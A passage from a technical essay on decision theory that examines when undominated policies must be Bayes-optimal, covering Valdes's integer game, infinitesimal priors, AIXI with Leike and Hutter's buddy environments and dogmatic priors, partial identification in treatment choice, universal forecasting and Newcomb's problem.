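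A robot that keeps updating its weights can work out each choice as it arises, as a Bayesian inspector can. If it reset its weights to be equal at every step, it would split the red cake evenly and lose the benefit of the bet.

The owners are harder to hold to the plan. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gains nothing by letting the robot continue. If he can switch it off or demand a new agreement, Alice has less reason to accept the bet. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the owners remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where the owners keep some control over the robot.

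Desai and colleagues studied when a losing principal would notice. Their simulated robot moves around a grid with two goals. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is slippery, so that one move in five goes astray. The robot is given both models from the start and plans with them, so it doesn't learn by trial and error, despite the paper's title.

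When every move succeeded, the robot set off towards goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. By then, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about 17% of its starting value, since 0.8 to the eighth power is about 0.168. At each step, the researchers ran 100 simulations under the second principal's model to estimate how much reward that principal still expected. The estimate stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. On slippery ground, the first move went astray. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight immediately dropped to zero and could never recover.

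## Avoiding an unknown number: infinite states and randomisation

Critch's robot chooses a policy at random before it starts, and the complete class theorem assumes that every agent can randomise in a similar way. In its simplest form, the theorem also assumes finitely many states, observations and actions. A counterexample from 2023 drops both assumptions, so it isn't immediately clear which of them matters.

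It comes from *Let's look for coherence theorems* (Valdes, 2023), a LessWrong post that responds to Thornley. Some of Thornley's critics had said that the result he was looking for was a trivial corollary of the complete class theorem. Valdes wanted something precise enough to prove or refute, and chose the claim that if a strategy does not maximise expected utility, some other strategy dominates it.

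The claim concerns a player with perfect recall who acts over infinitely many turns. A hidden state represents everything she does not know, and the state and her actions determine an outcome. Outcomes need only a ranking, not numerical values, and the ranking may leave some pairs unranked. A strategy counts as maximising expected utility if it does so for some prior over the hidden states and some utility function that respects the ranking.

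### The game

The hidden state is one of infinitely many integers. The player may refuse to play or name an integer. If she names an integer, she loses if it is the hidden one and wins otherwise. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing. In Valdes's version, she names the integer by counting up, choosing at each turn whether to add one or stop, so she has only two actions at a time but infinitely many strategies.

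No strategy dominates refusing. If she plays and names 7, she does worse than refusing when the hidden integer is 7, and the same is true of every other integer she could name.

Yet refusing is not optimal for any prior. The probabilities of the infinitely many integers add up to one, so some integers have probabilities as close to zero as we like. If the player names an unlikely enough integer, her expected utility is close enough to that of a sure win to exceed the utility of refusing, however bad losing is.

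This is close to what Yudkowsky had asked Thornley for, which was a case, described in terms of the agent's behaviour, where the agent is neither dominated nor a Bayesian. The game is also awkward for Bayesians. A player who thinks every integer is possible has no optimal strategy, because for any integer she might name, another is less likely. Naming 7, for example, is optimal only if she is certain that the hidden integer is not 7.

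A commenter thought Valdes's definition of dominance was too strict. Under it, refusing a bet is undominated only because the player could lose, however good the odds and however large the prize, and it seems wrong to turn down every good bet for that reason. Valdes replied that the theorem itself is supposed to establish whether there are any odds to discuss.

### What changes at 102 integers

Suppose now that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. If the player names an integer that has probability p, her expected payoff is (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p. Naming it is better than refusing if p is below 1/101.

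With numerical payoffs, the counterexample doesn't need an infinite set. If there are 101 possible integers or fewer, refusing is Bayes-optimal for a player who thinks them all equally likely. With exactly 101, playing and refusing are both worth 0 to her. With 102 or more, at least one integer has a probability of 1/102 or less under any prior, and naming it has an expected payoff of at least 1/102. Refusing is therefore not optimal for any prior, though it is still undominated if the player has to settle on a single integer.

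The example needs a player who cannot randomise. Suppose she can pick one of 102 integers uniformly at random. If the hidden integer is among the 102, she names it with probability 1/102, and her expected payoff is 101/102 − 100/102 = 1/102. If it is not, she always gets 1. She does better than refusing in every state, so refusing is dominated. The commenter could therefore make a better complaint against the player who refuses, one that relies only on the odds of her own random choice and needs no odds on the hidden integer.

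Randomising does not help if the outcomes are only ranked. Valdes notes that losing might mean losing everything and dying, while winning might mean getting a cookie. If a loss is a million times as bad as a win is good, the player must spread her choice over more than a million and one integers for randomising to be better than refusing. For every ratio, some random choice is better than refusing, but no single random choice is better for every ratio, because each leaves some chance of losing in at least one state. A player with only a ranking cannot say which ratio is hers.

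If there are finitely many integers, an observer can always explain a refusal by supposing that the player hates losing enough, but if there are infinitely many, no finite dislike of losing is enough. Demski's derivation drops the axiom of continuity, so it would allow an infinite dislike. A player for whom losing is infinitely worse than winning is good will refuse whenever she gives every integer a positive probability.

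Valdes says that the complete class theorem settles games with a single turn and leaves open games with a fixed limit on the number of turns. But what matters is whether there are finitely many states and strategies, not how many turns there are, because the counterexample would be the same if the player named her integer in a single turn. If there are finitely many of both, and the ranking of outcomes is complete, every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some prior and some utilities.

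To see this, suppose each step down the ranking lowers utility by far more than all the steps above it combined. A rival strategy with different outcomes must do worse in at least one state, since otherwise it would dominate the original. That one loss can outweigh all the rival's gains elsewhere if the prior gives more weight to states where the original does well. Those states need more weight because a step down from a good outcome lowers utility by less.

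The ranking does have to be complete. An agent with an incomplete ranking can be undominated state by state even though no single utility function fits its choices. The agent that took B over A+ on heads and A over B+ on tails is an example.

Another exchange in the comments was about whether such cases disappear in more realistic settings. The commenter expected undominated strategies to concentrate around expected utility maximisation as the world gets richer, at least if the agent's ranking stays simple. Valdes answered that one can add any number of complicated rules to the integer game without changing its ranking of three outcomes. Valdes also pointed out that with infinitely many strategies, one needs a measure to say what share of them maximise utility. They did not reach a precise conjecture.

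### Dice and coins inside the state

In Valdes's model the hidden state includes the result of every die roll in the game, and the player compares strategies one state at a time. A small game from the same post shows how much this changes. Somebody rolls a twenty-sided die and tells the player only the last digit. She can pass or bet one point that a second roll will be higher.

If the dice are fair, a bet wins 70% of the time when the digit is 1, because the first roll was 1 or 11. It wins 25% of the time when the digit is 0, because the first roll was 10 or 20. A sensible player bets on a 1 and passes on a 0. But the states are the 400 possible pairs of rolls, and for each digit the bet wins on some pairs and loses on others. So none of the player's 1,024 strategies is dominated, including betting only on a 0. A Bayesian with odd enough beliefs about the dice could also follow that strategy.

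The random choice among 102 integers loses its advantage in the same way. Suppose the player picks her integer by rolling a 102-sided die, and a state specifies both the hidden integer and the result of the roll. If both are 40, she loses and would have done better by refusing. Randomising therefore no longer dominates refusing. But refusing is still not optimal for any prior, because every prior makes some integer unlikely enough to be worth naming.

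The three actions in *Complete Class* show the same dependence. Their payoffs in two possible worlds are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Tossing a fair coin to choose between the last two has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world, so it dominates the first action if the state doesn't include the result of the toss. If the state does include the result, there are four states, and the coin toss no longer dominates because it pays 1 in two of them, where the first action pays 2.

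| Plan | World 1, heads | World 1, tails | World 2, heads | World 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 10) on heads, (10, 1) on tails | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (10, 1) on heads, (1, 10) on tails | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The agent has nine plans, since it can choose any of the three actions after each result. All nine are undominated, because changing the action after either result always helps in one world and hurts in the other.

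But at these utilities the cautious action is still not optimal for any prior, because seeing the coin cannot give the agent beliefs under which both risky actions are worse. The four plans that take the cautious action after only one result are optimal only if that result has probability zero. So five of the nine undominated plans are not optimal for any full-support prior, even though there are only two worlds and one coin.

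The qualification "at these utilities" is necessary because, if only the order of the payoffs counts, an observer can raise the value of the middle outcome from 2 to 6. The cautious action is then optimal for somebody who thinks the two worlds equally likely, since 6 is more than 5.5. The observer would attribute the choice to a strong dislike of risk, an explanation that the infinite set of integers rules out.

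A second coin whose result is not part of the state would restore the theorem. An even mixture of the two coin plans is worth 5.5 in all four states, so it dominates the cautious action again. But the agent has to agree that the second coin is fair. If its result also becomes part of the state, there are eight states and the difficulty returns. However many coins are included in the state, the agent must accept the chances of another coin before the theorem supplies a prior.

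### Demski's coins and the source of the odds

A derivation of probability from dominance alone would show that an agent with no opinions about odds must either act as if it had some or miss an improvement that is available whatever the facts are. The coin examples do not show this, because a plan in them counts as an improvement based on its average over the results of a toss, and that average already uses the coin's probabilities.

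Demski regards the assumption that randomised policies come with probabilities as "much more central to the argument" than the known accuracy of a test. He makes the coins part of the world to remove that assumption. But within each original world, the agent must still rank whole plans that depend on the coins, so the proposal depends on what that ranking already contains.

In world 1 the agent must compare getting 2 for certain with getting 1 on heads and 10 on tails. If it doesn't care whether the 10 comes on heads or tails, it is treating the coin as fair. Dominance doesn't require this, though it seems reasonable. An agent that cares only about what happens on heads also satisfies dominance, and it will rank the plans very differently. Pivato's theorem, which Demski uses to turn such rankings into utilities, gives one number to the result on heads and another to the result on tails. Each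 number combines how likely that side of the coin is with how much the agent cares about what follows, just as the inspector's implied probability of a fault combined likelihood with stakes.

The coin also has to be independent of the facts. Suppose the agent suspects that the coin always lands heads in world 1 and tails in world 2. The agent would then value the plan in the second row of the table at 1 in both worlds, which is worse than the cautious action, and the plan in the third row at 10 in both. In the integer game, if whoever hides the integer can see the player's die and copy it, naming the number on the die loses every time. The theorem excludes these possibilities by assumption when the coin is outside the state and has the same known chances in every state, but the agent needs an opinion about them when the coin is part of the state.

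Demski's proposal is better understood as a way to derive probabilities for everything else from probabilities for coin tosses. An agent that treats its coins as fair and independent, values coin-dependent plans by their averages and avoids dominated plans will act as if it had a prior over the worlds. This result is still useful, because people agree about coins far more readily than about the chance that a machine is faulty. But someone who doubts that rational agents need probabilities at all can reject the assumption that the agent assigns them to coin tosses.

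### When the states really are infinite

Randomising and numerical payoffs eliminate refusal from the integer game, but other failures remain when there are infinitely many integers. Suppose the player always plays, and names the first integer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on. A rival strategy that did at least as well in every state could not name any integer more often than she does. It also could not refuse some of the time, because refusing would lower its expected payoff by a fixed amount even in states where she almost always wins. Its probabilities of naming each integer would have to add up to one, as hers do, so the two strategies would be the same. Her strategy is therefore undominated. But it is not optimal for any prior, because whatever the prior, she has some chance of naming the hidden integer and could reduce that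 chance by always naming a sufficiently unlikely one.

Statisticians add conditions to rule out such cases. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews these conditions. Wald's results for infinite sets required forms of *compactness*, which roughly means that every sequence of states or policies in the set has a part that closes in on a member of the set. The integers are not compact, because no part of the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on closes in on an integer.

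The available policies can have a similar gap. As the player spreads her choice evenly over more and more integers, her payoff approaches 1 in every state, but no strategy achieves 1 in every state, because she has to name an integer. The set of achievable risks is then not *closed*, meaning that it lacks some of the points its members approach. In the worst case, every policy is dominated. Duanmu and Roy give the example of someone who faces no uncertainty and must choose a loss greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Every choice is dominated because half that loss is also available.

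Wald also needed continuity, so that a small change in the state cannot make a policy's risk jump. Another of Duanmu and Roy's examples shows what can happen otherwise. A forecaster sees one toss of a coin and estimates its chance of heads, with squared error as the loss. The chance can be any number above 0, up to and including 1. Always answering 0 is undominated, because any other rule does worse when the chance of heads is small enough. But it is not optimal for any prior, because the best estimate is the average chance under the forecaster's beliefs, which is always above 0. Adding a state at 0 in which the coin always lands heads makes the set of states compact, but the risk then jumps there. When the set of states is compact and every policy's risk is continuous, Duanmu and Roy prove that a policy is Bayes-optimal if and only if no rival beats it by at least some fixed margin in every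 state. Every undominated policy meets this condition and is therefore Bayes-optimal.

When these conditions don't hold, statisticians may also count a policy as Bayesian if, for any margin, however small, some prior puts it within that margin of optimal. The player who halves her chances qualifies. If she were certain that the hidden integer was the twentieth, for example, her payoff would be only about 0.0001 below the best possible.

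They may also accept limits of Bayes-optimal policies. Suppose somebody measures an unknown quantity once, with normally distributed error, and uses the measurement as the estimate. This rule is not optimal for any prior, but it is the limit of Bayes estimates from wider and wider priors. Under squared error, it is undominated for one or two quantities, but Charles Stein showed that another rule dominates it when three or more are estimated together. A limit of Bayes-optimal policies can therefore be dominated. A third approach uses *improper* priors, whose total weight is infinite, such as a prior that spreads weight evenly over an infinite line. All three approaches have restrictions.

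Duanmu and Roy instead keep priors that add up to one but enlarge the number system to include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. In the integer game, a prior can then give each ordinary integer the same infinitesimal probability, and the player who halves her chances comes within an infinitesimal of the best payoff. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) sharpen the result in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, showing that a policy is undominated exactly when it is optimal, among ordinary policies, for a prior that gives every state a positive but possibly infinitesimal probability. This covers the forecaster from the discussion of full support who always gives heads a 0% chance, since 0% is the best ordinary forecast for somebody who thinks the chance of heads is infinitesimal. The theorem doesn't require compactness or continuity,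 but it assumes that the set of policies is convex, so the agent must still be able to randomise. If the player in the integer game cannot randomise and there are 102 possible integers, infinitesimals don't help justify her refusal, because they cannot make all 102 integers more likely than 1 in 102.

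## All computable environments: when every policy is undominated

The hidden integer stayed the same whatever the player did, and she only had to avoid it. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings also has to learn how they respond to its actions. For such an agent, a state is an *environment*, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any sequence of actions and observations. The agent's actions affect what it sees but don't change the rule, so an environment can serve as a state in the complete class theorem. The *environment class* is the set of environments over which one compares policies.

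The class of all computable environments contains, roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter designed an idealised Bayesian agent for this class, called AIXI, and proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that no policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no policy dominates any other for this class of environments, so the 2002 result does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

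### AIXI

At each step, AIXI chooses one of finitely many actions and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Value replaces risk here, so higher is better.

AIXI's prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, with more weight on simpler ones. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, its weight is 2 to the power −K, so an environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program has 20. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' theorem and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value. No computer can run AIXI exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence. The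 score averages a policy's value over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

Hutter can prove in one line that AIXI is undominated, because every environment has positive weight. The same argument works for any class of environments that one can list and any prior that gives each of them positive weight.

Hutter also shows that a rival's weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. This limit is weak for complicated environments, since a rival that loses 0.0005 of value in the 10-bit environment could gain as much as 0.512 in the 20-bit one. He regards being undominated as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and also looks for stronger conditions.

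### Buddy environments

Suppose somebody claims that policy B dominates policy A. Then B does better than A in some environment, so there must be a history, meaning a record of actions, observations and rewards, that both policies can produce and after which they act differently. To refute the claim, Leike and Hutter construct an environment where A does better:

1. It replays the observations and rewards in that history, whatever the agent does.
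2. At the point where A and B part, it checks the agent's action.
3. If the action is the one A would take, every later reward is 1. Otherwise every later reward is 0.

Both policies receive the same rewards until they first choose different actions. From then on, A receives the highest possible rewards and B the lowest, so B does not dominate A. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of A. One exists for every policy that differs from A, so no policy dominates A.

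The buddy environment also has to be computable. It is, even if A is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. Rewards after the parting must also have nonzero weight, but if they had none, B could not have gained anything by acting differently.

A small example shows the same thing without any programs. An agent goes left or right three times, sees nothing new in between, and receives its payoff at the end, so it has eight possible sequences of actions. Suppose there are eight environments, each of which pays 1 for a different sequence and 0 for the other seven. Each sequence then earns 1 in an environment where every other sequence earns 0, so no sequence dominates another.

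Every randomised policy is undominated too. In each environment, its expected payoff is its chance of producing the sequence that pays there. The eight chances add up to one, so a rival with a higher chance of one sequence must have a lower chance of another. Adding more environments wouldn't make any of these policies dominated by another, because whenever two of them differ, each already does worse than the other in some environment.

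Everything here is finite and the agent can randomise, so the complete class theorem guarantees that each policy is optimal under some prior. A prior that gives each environment a probability of 1/8 works for all of them, because every policy then has an expected payoff of 1/8. Under some other priors only one policy is optimal, such as going left every time when its environment has a probability of 0.3 and each of the others has 0.1.

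The inspector's four-state problem had the same defect, because its states allowed the test to be wrong in any way, just as the eight environments allow actions to have any consequences.

### A prior for any policy

The equal prior has a counterpart for all computable environments if the agent has a *finite lifetime*, meaning that it doesn't care about rewards after some step m. Leike and Hutter put m random bits in front of every program. When there are two actions, each bit determines whether the environment swaps them at one step. Averaged over the random bits, the agent's observations don't depend on its actions, so all policies are optimal. The eight environments are a small example of this, since each is the same environment with a different set of swaps.

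Their other construction makes a chosen policy the only optimal one by giving the agent reason to expect a worse outcome if it does anything else.

1. Choose a computable policy A and a small number ε. Start from any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight.
2. Construct a threatening environment. As long as the agent follows A, it produces observations and rewards with the same chances as the average of all environments under the starting prior. After the first departure from A, every reward is 0 forever.
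3. Form a new prior that gives the threatening environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the starting prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 91% and 9%.
4. Let the agent follow A. Both parts of the new prior predict the same observations, so no evidence favours one over the other and the weights stay where they are.
5. Compare the agent's options. Departing from A earns nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 otherwise, so with these weights it is worth at most 0.091. If following A is worth more than 0.1, the agent should follow A.

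The theorem is that, after any history A can produce, A's next action is the only optimal one if the expected value of continuing with A is above ε. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*.

Unlike the inspector who was certain that her machine was safe, an agent with this prior doesn't rule anything out. It gives some probability to environments where leaving A would bring a reward of 1 at every step, but it never leaves, so it never finds out whether it is in one of them. AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

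The agent can do very badly. Suppose it earns 1 for every binary digit it predicts correctly, and A gets every third digit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about A, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per digit, although guessing by coin toss would earn an average of 1/2. Given several slot machines, it can play the same one forever, as long as that machine pays out now and then.

If the agent runs forever, the condition about ε can fail, because the expected value of continuing with A may approach zero along some history and eventually fall below any ε chosen in advance. This cannot happen with a finite lifetime, because there are only finitely many histories. The value of continuing with A is above zero after each of them, since some environment with positive weight rewards A from then on, so some ε is smaller than all these values. There is also no need to assume that A is computable, since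 its actions over a finite lifetime fit in a finite table. With a finite lifetime, every policy is therefore the only optimal policy for some prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight.

The result is nearly as strong for an agent that runs forever. For any positive margin, every policy is within that margin of optimal for some such prior. This is because distant rewards count for very little, so a table of the agent's first actions determines almost all of the policy's value.

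The claim about agents is therefore true in this class of environments, but it rules out no behaviour. An agent that presses buttons at random is undominated, and so is one that does nothing. With a finite lifetime, both also act as some Bayesian would. Learning that an agent is undominated, or as-if Bayesian, gives an observer no reason to expect one action over another. Researchers who fit priors to human behaviour face the same difficulty.

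The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem, because its weights are also a prior. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it nearly the highest possible score. AIXI gets the highest score only when the score uses AIXI's own weights, and under other weights it can get close to the lowest.

One could object that dogmatic priors are contrived. AIXI's weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the *universal machine*, in effect the programming language, that runs them. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept a machine only if a short program can translate between it and a reference machine in each direction. If ε is 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the reference machine. In the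 other direction, the extra length depends mainly on the length of a description of A, ε and the reference machine, so a simple dogma such as "always go left" can pass. The proposal also requires somebody to choose the reference machine.

### Trials in other countries

A one-step decision with ordinary data can have the same problem. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider an official who must decide what share of a population to expose to a new policy. Welfare changes in proportion to that share. The official has estimates with normally distributed errors of known size, but even perfect estimates might not show whether the policy helps or harms. Economists call such an effect *partially identified*.

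In their main example, the estimates come from trials in other countries, and the official assumes that similar countries respond similarly. Suppose there is one trial abroad, and the effect at home can differ from the effect there by at most 5 points. If the true effect abroad is 2, the effect at home is somewhere between −3 and 7. Whenever the true effect abroad is between −5 and 5, the effect at home could be positive or negative.

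Their first theorem is that every decision rule is undominated if the effect at home could be positive or negative for some such range of true effects abroad. Even adopting the policy only when the trial abroad goes badly is undominated. Doing the opposite of what the test indicated was dominated for the inspector because she tested the machine she had to ship, whereas the trial measures the policy's effect in another country.

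To prove it, suppose that rule B dominates rule A and that the true effect abroad is 2. The policy may either help or harm at home. On average, B must expose at least as large a share of the population as A does if the policy helps, and no larger a share if it harms. The estimate has the same distribution in both cases, so each rule's average share is also the same in both, and the two rules' averages must be equal. The same argument applies to every effect abroad between −5 and 5. With normally distributed errors, two rules whose averages are equal throughout such a range must agree on almost every estimate. B is therefore essentially the same rule as A and cannot dominate it.

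When errors are normal, changing a foolish rule so that the official adopts the policy after a spectacular result abroad can make the rule worse. If the true effect abroad is 0 and the policy does harm at home, a spectacular estimate still has some chance of occurring, and the changed rule would then adopt a harmful policy. If errors are bounded, the theorem can fail. Suppose the error is never more than 1 and the two countries' effects never differ by more than 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that the policy helps at home, and one below −2 proves that it harms. A rule that acts on such proof and otherwise tosses a coin dominates tossing a coin every time.

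Requiring a rule to be Bayes-optimal for some prior excludes no rule here either. Suppose an official is sure that the effect abroad is between −4 and 4, and thinks that the effect at home is equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever the effect abroad is. She expects the same welfare from every rule, so every rule is Bayes-optimal for her.

Montiel Olea and colleagues contrast this with a trial in the official's own country, which gives a noisy estimate of the effect she cares about. A classic result by Karlin and Rubin then implies that a rule is dominated unless it adopts the policy exactly when the estimate exceeds some fixed threshold. Dominance is a useful test in that case, but a single change in what the data are about makes it useless.

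To choose among rules at home, the official needs a further standard. If she maximises welfare in the worst case, she keeps the status quo whatever the trial shows. If she minimises the largest regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result), she uses the data, but infinitely many rules are optimal when the sign is uncertain enough. Suppose the estimate's standard error is 2 points. One optimal rule exposes nobody if the estimate is below −4.93 and everybody if it is above 4.93, with the share rising linearly in between. Another raises the share along a normal curve. After an estimate of 5, the first rule exposes everybody and the second about 93%.

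Montiel Olea and colleagues also propose comparing rules by *profiled regret*. For each possible true effect abroad, this is the largest regret over all the effects at home compatible with it. With the numbers above, four rules compare as follows.

| True effect abroad | Straight-line rule | Normal-curve rule | Toss a coin | Do the opposite of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
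| 5 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 5 | 9.94 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.5 | 15 |

By this standard, the straight-line rule dominates the other three. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their main example, every rule that minimises the largest regret dominates the coin toss in profiled regret. They also prove that the straight-line rule dominates the normal-curve rule for a wide range of parameters, though not all.

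Profiled regret can exclude rules because it doesn't judge them in every state separately. It counts only the worst case for each effect abroad. If the effect abroad is 2 and the policy does harm at home, a coin toss is better than the straight-line rule, but this doesn't count because the worst case at 2 is a policy that would have helped a lot. Profiled regret is therefore more pessimistic than dominance alone requires. The official must also decide which states to group together, and Montiel Olea and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher.

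### Prediction without action

Large classes are much less of a problem for an agent that only predicts. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, considers a forecaster who gives probabilities for each item in a sequence just before seeing it. A *process* generates the sequence, and the forecasts do not affect it. The loss is logarithmic, and Ryabko measures how much more the forecaster loses, on average, than somebody who knows the process.

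Ryabko proves that, for any set of processes and any forecaster, some Bayesian mixture of processes from the set does almost as well as the forecaster on every process in the set. After n steps, the mixture's total extra loss is at most 8 log n plus a smaller term. For a million binary predictions, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per prediction, and this average shrinks as the number of predictions grows.

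It follows that Bayesian mixtures are an *essentially complete class* for long-run average loss, meaning that for every forecaster there is a mixture at least as good on every process in the set. Ryabko's result needs no conditions such as compactness, which Wald's theorems for infinite sets required, but it covers only a particular kind of loss and ignores differences that disappear in the long-run average.

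Forecasters can hedge with little extra loss. A mixture that gives one forecaster a weight of 1/1,000 assigns every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that forecaster assigns it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that forecaster's by at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence. This makes the choice of universal machine matter much less for forecasting than for AIXI. A different machine changes the weights, but for computable sequences without randomness it changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

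An agent that acts can't hedge like this, because it has to take one action at a time, and each action may rule out the rewards of another. In the eight environments, an even mixture of "always left" and "always right" earns half the payoff in each of the two environments where one of those policies succeeds. An even mixture of all eight sequences earns an eighth.

Acting also affects what the agent can learn. A forecaster sees the weather whatever the forecast was, so a bad prior loses weight as the evidence comes in. An agent that expects disaster from turning right never turns right, so it gets no evidence about what would have happened. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. Threats to later rewards then don't affect its choices.

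Even for prediction, Ryabko's theorem doesn't establish the whole claim about agents. If no forecaster can reduce the long-run average loss to zero on every process in a set, then every forecaster is dominated. For any forecaster, there is a process on which its average loss doesn't go to zero. Mixing its forecasts evenly with those of a forecaster who knows that process produces a new forecaster whose average loss there does go to zero. On every other process, the mixing adds at most one bit to the total loss, which disappears in the long-run average. In AIXI's class, by contrast, every policy is undominated.

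The guarantee also holds only for processes in the set. Ryabko shows that if the true process lies outside it, every Bayesian mixture of forecasters from the set may do badly compared with the best of them, even though some other forecaster would not. He concludes that it is better to choose a set large enough to contain the truth. The same advice has a drawback for an agent designer, because dominance rules out no policies when the class of environments is large enough.

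### Narrower classes and other standards

One reply to Leike and Hutter is to exclude the environments that cause the problem. Excluding exotic programs is not enough, because a buddy environment needs only a few hidden situations and simple rules for moving between them. The problem arises because a single action has permanent results. Hutter's 2002 paper considers a class of environments without such actions, the *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every situation, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

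Narrowing the class of environments isn't enough to make dominance informative. In one of the simplest recoverable environments, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out with fixed but unknown chances. Always playing the left machine is undominated, however often it fails to pay, because any policy that sometimes plays the right machine does worse if the left pays out nine times in ten and the right never does.

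The narrower class permits a stronger standard. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimising* if its average reward approaches the best possible, whichever environment in the class is the true one. He proves that if any policies achieve this in a given class, then a Bayesian who puts positive weight on every environment in the class does too. Such policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes. For example, an agent with m steps can act at random for roughly the first m to the power 2/3 and then follow the plan that looks best. With a million steps, it would explore for about 10,000, or 1% of the total.

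Always playing the left machine fails this test, so here the class, the prior and the standard together rule out at least one policy. The agent must also care enough about the distant future for exploration to be worthwhile. If it discounts rewards by a fixed percentage per step, it always looks the same short distance ahead, and Hutter's guarantee doesn't apply. The main limitation is the assumption that every mistake is reversible, which a designer can't make when worried about an agent breaking something irreplaceable.

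Regret can be used to rank policies without narrowing the class of environments, and some theorems about trained agents assume a bound on it. In the eight environments, any fixed sequence has a regret of 1 in the seven that reward a different sequence. Choosing among all eight sequences with equal probability has a regret of 7/8 in every environment, which is the smallest possible worst case. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the policy of acting at random. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 sequences, and the smallest worst-case regret is within a millionth of the maximum. Minimising regret can select a more useful policy only if the class lets an agent learn something before its mistakes become irreversible.

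Another option is to judge policies only by their long-run performance. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best still achievable to shrink to zero in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no policy satisfies this for all computable environments. The *weak* version requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero. AIXI doesn't satisfy it, but Lattimore designed a variant called BayesExp that does, by adding deliberate exploration. This standard excludes dogmatic agents, and whether a policy meets it doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine.

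Leike and Hutter still doubt that this is a good standard. It compares the agent with the best it could still do, whatever it has already done. An agent that walks into a trap where every reward is zero does as well as possible by this standard from then on, because no action there could earn more. BayesExp must also explore even when it expects exploring to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. They end by asking which standards of optimality would be good for generally intelligent agents.

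Later work has developed the same options without removing their drawbacks. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's attractive properties, though every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments. It also notes that bad priors can prevent AIXI from learning to act optimally, and that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, alleviates the problem. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. This makes it try actions that a dogmatic agent would avoid, including harmful ones.

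*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. It observes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for universal agents because these agents have to succeed in environments too varied for the usual simplifying assumptions, such as the Markov property.

The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), AIQI, estimates the value of actions without first building a model of the environment. The paper proves that if an agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal in every environment in a class, it also does so in the Bayesian mixture of those environments. This performance premise does exclude some policies, such as always playing the left slot machine. But it concerns only the long run, so an agent can satisfy it after any finite number of mistakes.

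## An agent whose choice is predicted: states that depend on the policy

AIXI's environments respond to actions the agent has already taken, but people often respond earlier, to what they expect the agent to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If other drivers can't tell how the car will drive, driving carefully prevents accidents and makes the journey a little longer. Once drivers know that cars of this type rarely take risks, they may cut these cars off more often, which makes careful driving slower and less safe. The result depends on the car's policy as well as its action at a given junction.

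The complete class theorem assumes that the states do not depend on what the agent chooses, and that mixing two policies averages their risks. Both assumptions can fail when someone predicts what the agent will choose.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent takes either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and the agent cares only about expected dollars.

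The obvious states are "full" and "empty".

| Policy | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

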